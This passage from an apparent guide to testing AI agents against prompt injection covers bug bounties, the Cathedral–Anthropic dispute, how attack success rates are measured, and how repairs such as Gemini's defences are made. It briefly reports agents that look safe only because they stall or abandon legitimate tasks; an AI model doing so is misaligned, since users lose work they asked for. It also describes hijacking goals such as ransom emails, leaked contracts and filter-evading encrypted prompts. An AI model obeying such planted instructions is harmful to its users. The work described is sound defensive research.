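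Alt Security said that fixes existed for the five flaws it had made public, but that many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed (Matthews, 2026, *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). Publicity may have prompted the fixes, or Alt Security may have waited for fixes before publishing, as researchers often do. Either way, a company using such a product could be exposed to a flaw that its supplier knows about and the company doesn't.

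Attacks seen in real use are worth studying because somebody thought they were worth carrying out. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that had apparently slipped past a phishing detector. Their makers had relied on tricks such as cropping the page, hiding parts of it or stretching a logo, rather than on sophisticated mathematics. Testers can learn from this to try simple attacks before difficult ones. But a team that waits for real attacks lets somebody else suffer the first one, and it learns only of attacks that someone detected.

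### Rules for outside testers

Someone who attacks a company's product without permission may break computer-crime laws or the product's terms of use, even if they only want to report what they find. A programme that pays people for reporting flaws, often called a bug bounty, gives permission in advance. Its terms normally set out which systems people may attack, which methods they may use, how they should report a flaw and which flaws earn money. For the email assistant, the terms might allow researchers to attack test accounts but forbid them to open real employees' mail.

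The terms also affect what researchers look for. If the company pays for reports of attacks that steal data but not of attacks that produce false summaries, few people will spend a week trying to make the assistant mislead an employee. Most programmes pay only for results, so a month without reports costs the company little, but it is weak evidence of security because skilled researchers may not have been looking.

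A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, says that US copyright law restricts attempts to get around technical locks, and that exemptions from the Copyright Office give researchers only limited room to work on protected systems. It also reports that the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have promoted immunity for researchers who stay within an authorised disclosure scheme.

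A company's promise binds only the company. If a researcher gets into the email assistant through a supplier's calendar add-on, the supplier may not have agreed to the test, and the company generally can't give permission on its behalf. The company should therefore list the connected services that are out of bounds or get the suppliers' consent first.

Researchers who find a flaw usually follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. This took about five months for EchoLeak. The process is harder to apply to language models. An attack on one model may also work on others, so the researcher may have to inform several developers. A repair may also only make the attack less likely to succeed, so publishing the exact wording could help attackers long after the repair is announced.

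Longpre and colleagues addressed these problems in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They proposed standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, so that a developer can quickly reproduce a problem and judge its severity. They also wanted AI developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and offer safe harbour to those who send them. Finally, they called for a way to share reports with everyone a flaw might affect, since a private report to one developer doesn't reach the others.

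Parts of such a system exist. *FLARE-AI* lists the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported harms, and the AI Vulnerability Database, which accepts cases from users. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle security flaws, publishes notices that a company's security tools can process automatically. These notices help most when a flaw belongs to a particular version of a product. It is harder to write a useful notice for a model that obeys a persuasive email one time in 50.

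### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents, working under Anthropic's reward programme, had got into the company's internal systems. In a draft report that The Washington Post reviewed, Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. The agents got in through flaws in other companies' business software, according to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), which draws on the Post's reporting.

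Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held business contacts and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It added that the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The "12 hours" and "several days" figures can both be true, but they give different impressions of how hard the attack was, so anyone quoting "12 hours" should say whether it includes the failed attempts.

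The two sides also disagreed about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. A longer Chinese account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Cathedral had warned the suppliers of the flawed software and withheld their names for security reasons.

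According to the same account, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access that day. It also said it disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. If Anthropic is right, the exercise tested its detection and response as well as its defences, which a test on a copy could not have done.

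Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the newspaper's invitation and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems is risky for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports the finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules. Both parties had commercial reasons to tell the story their way, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic went public less than a month later.

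An outsider could judge whether Cathedral disclosed everything only with a full record of what its agents did. Such disputes are likely to recur as more researchers use agents, which can open thousands of files before anyone decides whether they should. "Minimum access" is also ambiguous. A researcher might consider one salary record necessary to prove that the route works, while the company might prefer a list of file names.

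A reward programme can reduce disputes by stating when a tester has proved enough and must stop. It can also require agents to keep a complete log, which the researcher submits with the report. For the email assistant, the company could plant a marked file with invented contents in each sensitive folder and pay the full reward to anyone who retrieves one. Researchers could then prove they had access without opening a real contract.

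## Measuring the results

Suppose testers choose ten of the email assistant's tasks, attack each one 20 times, and succeed 12 times, with the successes spread across three of the tasks. The company could correctly report an attack success rate of either 6% (12 of 200 attempts) or 30% (three of ten tasks).

### Attempts, tasks and budgets

The *per-attempt* rate divides successes by attempts. The *per-task* rate is the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeds at least once. It depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets, so careful reports give it as a rate *within k attempts*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that most published "attack success rates" for jailbreaks are the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that succeed. A team can therefore raise its rate just by allowing more attempts per goal.

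If *k* independent attempts each have the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The same formula applies to rare failures under heavy use.

Testers who have recorded many attempts at a task can also directly estimate the success rate within a smaller number of attempts. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, calculates the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the record would include at least one success. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, this chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a task with two successes in 25 attempts, the estimated success rate within five attempts is 37%. *Cortex* calculates the rate for each task and then averages the results, which avoids assuming that all tasks are equally hard.

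### CAISI's study of a hijacked agent

In January 2025 CAISI published a study that shows why that assumption matters. It tested an agent that ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's models, but the method is still useful. CAISI used the AgentDojo environment, fixed some faults in it and added new hostile goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address.

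The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, practising on a random selection of the office tasks. They tested the attacks on office tasks they had held back, to guard against attacks that worked only on the practice tasks, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat environments, which the team had not used for practice.

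CAISI then looked more closely at five hostile goals:

1. Send a harmless email to a stranger.
2. Download and run a malicious program.
3. Send a stranger a two-factor login code.
4. Send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day.
5. Email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

The average success rate across the five was 57% on a single attempt and rose to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

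With *p* = 0.57, the formula puts the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts at 1 − 0.43²⁵, which is less than a billionth short of 100%. The measured rate was only 80% because the attacks did not all have the same odds. If attacks succeeded 71% of the time on four of the five goals and never on the fifth, the average for one attempt would be 57%. After 25 attempts, the four would almost certainly have succeeded and the fifth would still have failed, for an average of 80%. The real rates may not have split this way, but any mixture of easy and hard tasks pulls the average below the formula's prediction.

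The same thing happens with newer models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark at three budgets, and the table compares them with the formula.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Formula with *p* = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula slightly overestimates the success rate at ten attempts and greatly overestimates it at 100. Someone who knew only the single-attempt rate would have expected almost every attack to succeed eventually.

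Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, replace the single *p* with a separate value for each harmful request. They assume the values follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate after a large number of attempts *N* is then roughly 1 − *cN*^(−α), where *c* and α are fitted to the test results. A small α means many requests almost never succeed, so the rate climbs slowly. Using 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

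Feng and colleagues also found that the number of attempts can determine which of two attacks works better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to the text did worse than a more elaborate one on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A company should therefore report success rates for several numbers of attempts, including as many as a patient attacker could make.

CAISI's average does not account for severity, so a harmless email counts as much as a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but some of the five attacks succeeded far more often and others far less. The malicious program attack often succeeded and was serious, since it could enable many other attacks. Stealing the files succeeded less often but would do great damage.

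An average can even improve while the danger stays the same. If the harmless email succeeded 90% of the time and a developer blocked it completely, the average over the five goals would drop by 18 points, but the ransom attack would be as likely as before. The email assistant's testers should report a separate rate for each kind of harm, along with its severity, because an average dominated by rude replies could easily hide a few leaked contracts.

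### What zero successes mean

If 300 attacks on the assistant all fail, the measured success rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, which is the success rate at which all *n* attacks would fail only 5% of the time. Any higher rate would make that result even less likely. The bound is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* (about 1% for 300 attacks).

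For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 similar attacks would succeed about 100 times. The test can't confidently rule this out, but it doesn't show that it will happen.

Few published results of zero include such a bound. *NetInjectBench* (2026), which tests agents that manage computer networks, is an exception. One of its defences allowed no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives an upper limit of 1.58%. The formula above gives 1.2%, but the paper used a different, two-sided interval. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios but gives no bound. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones that matter, the upper bound would be about 2.3%.

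Testing for rare failures takes many more trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that bringing the upper bound on the failure rate below 1% requires 299 clean trials, compared with about 3,000 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 items. A clean result from 520 trials is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

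These calculations assume independent trials, but many test sets contain ten or 20 rewordings of one idea. If one rewording fails, the others probably will too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group of rewordings and ρ measures how closely results within a group agree. With groups of ten and a modest ρ of 0.1, 300 attempts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones.

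Counting trials takes even more care when attacks are adaptive. An expert who sends 100 emails, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has carried out one trial by Kaur's definition. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or a fresh automated attacker. Counting each email separately would make one failed campaign look like a large sample and overstate the evidence that the system is secure.

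One failed campaign can still be strong evidence that an assistant is strong if the attacker is good at telling weak systems from strong ones. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign would break a weak assistant 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. It would therefore fail against the strong assistant 90% of the time and the weak one 10% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds that the assistant is strong by nine. If the campaign would break the strong assistant 85% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Real percentages are hard to obtain. A team can estimate how often a campaign breaks weak systems by running it on one it knows to be weak, such as a copy of the assistant with its defences removed. If the attacker can't break that copy either, its failure against the real assistant is very little evidence that the assistant is strong.

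**The bound covers only attacks like those in the test.** Kaur notes that a clean result sets no limit on failures in real use without some assumption linking test attacks to real ones. In CAISI's study, the old attacks succeeded about 11% of the time and new attacks 81%. Running the old attacks many more times would have made the 11% estimate very precise without revealing the higher rate. Willison (2026) discusses 6,000 failed attempts at prompt injection. Treated as independent trials, they would put the upper bound at 0.05%, but he warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. He advises against deploying a system in which one injection could do irreversible damage.

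### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured success rate is then *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

When successes are rare, false positives can outnumber them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks on the email assistant succeed, and the judge correctly labels 95% of successes but mislabels 5% of failures as successes. It will report about 59 successes, of which about 50 are false. The measured success rate is then 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%.

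Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. In their example, half the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. For one system, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. For the other, it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. Checking the judge's overall accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because it is the same for both systems.

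If a team knows *t* and *f* for a particular system, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate as (measured rate − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). To find *t* and *f*, people have to label a sample of replies, including some that the judge recorded as failed attacks.

Published error rates for judges vary widely. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on replies from four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. One judge's accuracy on direct harmful requests ranged from 45% to 58%, depending on which model wrote the replies.

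Those figures overstate how often a judge errs over a whole test, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. However, an attack success rate counts flagged replies as successes, and people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled replies harmful.

The problem is worst for attacks that generate many replies and count as successful if the judge flags any of them. One attack in the study sampled up to 10,000 replies per request. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to false alarms, so a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its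 flagged replies that people had confirmed. Using several judges did not reliably fix this, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

*RedDarwin* (2026) reports a much better result with a newer judge, a DeepSeek model that scored jailbreak attempts. Two people each checked the same 100 replies and agreed with it on 95 and 96 of them. The judge put the success rate at 47%, while the people put it at 42% and 45%, so the judge still leaned towards counting too many successes. This result doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the sample included ordinary failures as well as apparent successes. A 95% agreement rate is good enough when nearly half the attacks work, but when only one in 100 does, errors of that size could account for most of the reported successes.

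Changing the judge can also change which model looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

The programs that check what an agent did can contain mistakes too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that one AgentDojo check required the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent that sent the right message and an additional one failed the task. After the researchers fixed this and similar faults, GPT-4o's success at users' tasks under attack rose from 61% to 72%. In another benchmark, the test forced the attacker's tool on the agent. Removing that feature cut the attack success rate for the same model from 74% to 9%.

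### Measuring legitimate work as well

Because a weak or idle agent can look safe, testers also record how often it completes its users' tasks, normally and under attack. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack and 50% under attack. An attack can disrupt the user's task even if it fails to achieve the attacker's goal.

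An agent can complete the user's task, obey the attacker, do both, or do neither. The table shows invented results for two assistants, each given 100 tasks with a planted email.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task, resists the attack | 80 | 21 |
| Completes the task, obeys the attacker | 8 | 9 |
| Fails the task, resists the attack | 10 | 69 |
| Fails the task, obeys the attacker | 2 | 1 |

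Assistants A and B both have an attack success rate of 10%. But among the tasks each assistant completes, the attacker succeeds in eight of A's 88 (about 9%) and nine of B's 30 (30%).

For this reason, *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) reports the attack success rate among completed tasks. But if an agent completes few tasks, the rate is based on few cases. One combination of agent and model had a 100% attack success rate in one category, but it had completed only three of the user's tasks in that category. The company should publish all four numbers from a table like the one above, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

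An agent that fails to act can appear to resist attacks. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions. The researchers read the records and found that the agent often put off financial actions because it treated the request as too vague. They then instructed it to act without asking for clarification, so that the test would measure resistance to attacks more than reluctance to act. They also counted attempts at the harmful action separately from completed ones, which catches cases where the agent follows the attacker's instructions but gets a detail wrong.

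### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if both describe the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately.

Their main example of the first condition failing is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the method that scored 89% had 392 attempts per request, across 49 settings of the model, and needed only one to succeed, while the other had a single attempt. With 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 98% of cases.

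Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, up to 50 times each. When the model was set to give highly varied answers, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88% with about the same number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but much of the jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from repetition.

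The requests themselves can be poor measures of safety. The same earlier study treated explaining how paid adult websites work as a violation of providers' policies. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of its ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answered the other nine would get a bad score even though it had behaved acceptably.

Developers' own figures are no easier to compare. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several models from the first half of 2026. Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use, some of them at several budgets. OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5, which covered known attacks through connected services. Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models. If a buyer ranked these products by their published numbers, the ranking would mostly reflect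 differences between the tests.

Research on defences has the same problem. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) concludes that nobody can rank two published defences against injection without running both again, because the papers use different benchmarks and measures. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence on several benchmarks, does not combine the attack success rates into one figure because each benchmark defines success differently. It also reports technical failures, such as timeouts, separately, because a server crash during an attack could otherwise be counted as a successful defence.

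To compare two versions of the email assistant, the team should give both the same tasks, attacker, budget and judge, and check the judge's errors on each version. The same attacker can send different emails to each version. If the team replays attacks it developed against the old version, the new one will look more secure than it is. An automated attacker that starts afresh against each version, with the same number of attempts, gives a fairer comparison.

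Running both versions on the same tasks also makes differences easier to detect, because the team can look at the tasks where the results disagree. In *NetInjectBench*, two defences had different results in 24 cases. In all 24, the defence with no unsafe actions prevented one that the other defence, a model checking the agent's decisions, had let through. If the two were equally good, chance would have divided these cases roughly evenly between them.

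Without such pairing, small improvements take a lot of testing to confirm. Kaur estimates that a team would need about 3,700 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. That is more than ten times the 299 failure-free trials needed to bring the upper bound on one version's failure rate below 1%.

Much of a red team's work doesn't require measuring a failure rate. If one planted email makes the assistant send out a contract, and the team can reproduce the failure, the company has enough evidence to start fixing it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism because it shows that a failure exists without estimating how common it is.

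## Repairing what is found and checking the repair

Suppose a red team's planted email has made the assistant send a contract to an outside address. The company has to confirm the failure, decide how urgent it is, find someone to repair it, and check that the repair stops similar attacks as well as that one email.

Google has described how it does this for Gemini, the AI assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection requires ongoing work rather than a single fix. The process he describes maintains the layers of defence that Google introduced in its earlier *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

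### From report to catalogue

Google keeps a single catalogue of attacks found by human red teams, automated attackers and outside researchers who claim rewards, along with attacks that other people have published. It also invites some researchers to live events where they can attack features before release. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it is already in the catalogue, label its technique and impact, and assign it to the people responsible for the repair.

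**Reproducing the attack.** A model can respond differently to the same email, so one failed replay doesn't mean the report was wrong. The team should replay the attack many times on the version and settings in the report and record how often it works, because it will need that rate to judge the repair. If the email worked 30% of the time before the repair, 20 failed replays in a row afterward are strong evidence that something changed, because that would happen less than 0.1% of the time with an unrepaired assistant. If the email rarely worked before the repair, the team needs many more replays.

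**Removing duplicates.** An automated attacker can return hundreds of emails that use the same trick, and a team that treated each as a separate finding would spend weeks on duplicates. But two such emails may need different repairs if one leaks data through a link and the other through the mail tool. *AutoPI* describes another automated tester, ASPIRE, which counts each combination of harm, method and environment as one vulnerability. ASPIRE found 81 distinct vulnerabilities when it only explored and 24 when it only refined attacks that already worked, although refining had a slightly higher success rate.

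**Rating the finding.** Google labels each finding's impact, but Gavish doesn't explain how Google decides which findings to repair first. For the email assistant, the rating should depend on what the attacker gains, what access they need, how reliably the attack works and whether anyone can undo the damage. A low success rate shouldn't lower the rating much, because an attacker can send the email repeatedly. People also disagree about ratings, as Microsoft and the US vulnerability database did over EchoLeak, so the record should include both the score and the reasons for it.

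Each repair needs a person responsible for it and a deadline. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Adversa found a way to make the chatbot Grok leak users' chats and personal data. Grok's developer learned of the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data in August. Users could not tell whether a repair had failed or nobody had made one.

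### Choosing the layer

The company could stop the contract leak at several points, and the table compares five of them.

| Repair | Speed | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Block the reported wording or link | Hours | The same trick in other words |
| Ask the employee before any attachment goes to an outside address | Fast, if the software already supports it | Employees who approve without reading, and leaks by other routes |
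| Rewrite the standing instructions | Fast | Emails that persuade the model to ignore them |
| Retrain the detector that screens incoming mail | Slower, because it needs new examples | Attacks that look like ordinary business mail |
| Retrain the model | Slowest, and usually only the developer can do it | Techniques missing from the training |

Google's defences cover a similar range. It keeps its fixed rules in a central policy engine, where staff can change them through settings. These rules decide when a user must confirm an action, which web addresses are safe to show and which tools the assistant may use in sequence. For an immediate threat, staff can add a "point fix", such as a pattern that matches the text of a known attack, which is faster than retraining the detectors. Some other defences are language models with their own instructions, which staff rewrite and retest. Google also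 trains Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions.

A fast repair can still stop many versions of an attack. The confirmation rule would catch the contract leak however the attacker worded the email, while months of retraining might only make the leak less likely. The company using the email assistant could add the rule and block the reported wording on the first day, then report the weakness to the model's developer. The rule would limit the harm while the developer works on the cause.

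The layer where a repair is made also determines who benefits from it. According to *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for that model, Anthropic found that some of the model's responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions on its claude.ai website, and planned to address the problem in later models through training. That order was sensible for people using the website, but a company that reaches the model through the programming interface writes its own instructions, so it would not have received the first repair. When a provider announces a fix, its customers need to ask whether it is in the model or only in the provider's own product.

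### Testing with and without the repair

Google uses a tool called Simula to generate variants of each new attack, then uses them both to train defences and to test them, so a repair is tested on more than the attack that prompted it. Gavish reports that this workflow increased the production of such data by 75%. That figure measures volume and doesn't show how much the variants differ from one another.

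Google splits the variants into training and validation sets so that it can test a detector on unseen examples. If a team generates 1,000 rewordings of one email and splits them at random, almost every validation example will closely resemble a training example, and the detector could score well even if it can recognise only that email. Keeping some techniques out of training entirely gives a harder and more informative test.

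The final check covers the complete product. Google simulates attacks on several Workspace applications, using a standard set of test material, with and without the new or changed defence. Suppose Google tests the email assistant with 200 attack variants, and 30 succeed without a new detector but only six succeed with it. The detector stopped 24 attacks that the other defences did not stop. If six had succeeded both times, the detector would have added nothing measurable, even if it had flagged most of the 200, because the other defences already stopped those attacks.

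Gavish says that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful without making the model less efficient at routine work. But the post gives no attack success rates from before or after any repair, so companies that copy the process can't tell from the post how well it works for Google.

The comparison is also less demanding than a new attack, because variants of catalogued attacks are still a fixed set, though a large one, and a real attacker who meets the repaired product will try something else. The team should therefore also have a person or an automated attacker attack the repaired version afresh, much as OpenAI does when it retrains its browser agent. Standard benchmarks may be little help here. By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI considered common robustness tests saturated, meaning that the company's latest models already scored too well for the tests to show further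 improvement.

### What training added for Gemini

An earlier Google study shows how different a repair can look under the two kinds of test. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes an automated attacker that constantly tried to make Gemini misuse its tools or reveal private information. The researchers used it to test six defences:

- *In-context learning* puts examples of how to handle an attack into the model's prompt.
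- *Spotlighting* marks off the untrusted text.
- *Paraphrasing* rewrites the untrusted text, which can break an attack that depends on exact wording.
- A *classifier* looks for injections.
- *Self-reflection* has the model review its own behaviour.
- A *perplexity filter* looks for text that a language model finds statistically unusual.

Defences such as spotlighting and self-reflection considerably reduced the success of basic attacks that didn't adapt to them. Both became much less effective once the attacker could learn from the defences and adjust. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in other published defences five months later.

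The researchers then tried *adversarial training*, or training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Their automated attacker generated injections aimed at sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and they fine-tuned Gemini to ignore each injection and carry out the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal performance. Google DeepMind still warned that no model is completely immune, and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

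Test results for newer models depend heavily on the attacker. *AutoPI* cites a 2026 Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When the attacker could use only one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently didn't use it enough. A team that checked a repair only with the general attacker would have considerably overestimated the model's safety.

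Other results are more encouraging. *AutoPI* ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and the most successful broke six of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. A standard attack template broke four, so adapting gained the attacker little. Some of the same attackers broke Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, in more than two thirds of a larger set of scenarios. Haiku's developer trains its models to resist prompt injection, but this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from that training. The attackers were tools that academic researchers can run, and a developer's own attacker might do better.

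### When more attacks give a weaker defence

A November 2026 study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that, in three of four set-ups, training against the tool that found the larger number of successful attacks produced a weaker defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes the clearest case.

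The researchers used two published automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, to attack the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each attacker's working attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither copy had seen.

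The test used 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model, so the results reflect known weak spots, not ordinary use. Under the most successful of the three attacks against each copy, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection failed in 19 tasks (47.5%) and the one trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection failed in 11 (27.5%).

The first copy failed 19 of the 40 tasks and the second failed 11, but these totals alone don't establish how strong the evidence is that the second copy is less vulnerable. If the two copies were equally vulnerable and had faced separate random sets of 40 tasks, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. They faced the same tasks, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures they shared. If the first copy also failed all 11 tasks that the second failed, the copies differed on eight tasks, and the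 second did better on all eight. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If they shared no failures, they differed on 30 tasks, split 19 to 11, which would happen by chance about 20% of the time.

Finding the same pattern in three of four set-ups adds some support, but not much. If the two collections were equally good, RL-Hammer's would still come out ahead in at least three of four set-ups in nearly a third of such studies. Luck can also affect the search for attacks. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) ran a different kind of automated search against GPT-4o-mini 28 times and found that the random starting point alone produced an eightfold spread in outcomes. A firmer comparison would repeat both the attack search and the training from several starting points and test the results on more tasks.

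The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to attackers that find one successful trick and reuse it across tasks. Both tools have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compare wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of these near-identical attacks may learn to resist a few tricks but remain vulnerable to others.

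This easily explains why PISmith's extra attacks added little, but less easily why the copy trained on them did worse. Both tools produced repetitive attacks, and both collections stopped gaining much variety early on. A separate experiment makes it more plausible that training on repetitive attacks does actual harm. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) added machine-generated attacks to a model's training, and these clustered around two templates. An unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%, according to *AutoPI*.

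The November study presents PIPETTE, a system built to address the repetition. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts, on average. Attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

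Because PIPETTE changes both the attacks and the way the agent checks its actions, its results don't show how much variety contributes by itself. The task check probably accounts for part of the improvement. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, adding a similar check to adversarial training reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%. The success rate of an adaptive attack fell less, from 40% to 27.5%.

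*AutoPI* measures the variety of attacks using a published list of 34 injection techniques. Against Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts allowed per scenario, refining a strong existing attack broke 67% of scenarios using 20 of the techniques, while working through the whole list broke 43% using 31. The first method is better for showing that a model is weak, but the second looks better for deciding what to repair. Nobody has yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks to test whether the broader collection produces a stronger defence.

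### Signs of a false repair

A repair may block only the exact wording of the reported attack. To check for this, testers can keep the attacker's goal but change how the instruction is written and where it is hidden. OpenAI, for example, trains its models against injections in emails, tool calls, code and images. Blocking phrases is also of limited use when instructions are disguised. The Grok attack encrypted its instructions, and SC Media reports that safeguards that scan incoming text didn't recognise them.

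A lower attack success rate can hide the same problem. *AutoPI* cites tests by ASPIRE in which PIGuard reduced the success rate more than two other defences, MELON and Spotlighting. But PIGuard removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON and 7.3% for Spotlighting. None of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked, so an attacker facing PIGuard would fail more often but still have every method available. The team should therefore check both how often attacks succeed after a repair and which vulnerabilities remain.

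Training may also make an agent worse at legitimate work. Zorz reports that standard training can teach an agent to give up as soon as something it reads seems suspicious, which stops the attack but leaves the user's request unfinished. PIPETTE seems to avoid this. Its version of Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. That is a difference of only three tasks out of 97, so it's safer to conclude that the training did no obvious damage than that it made the agent more useful.

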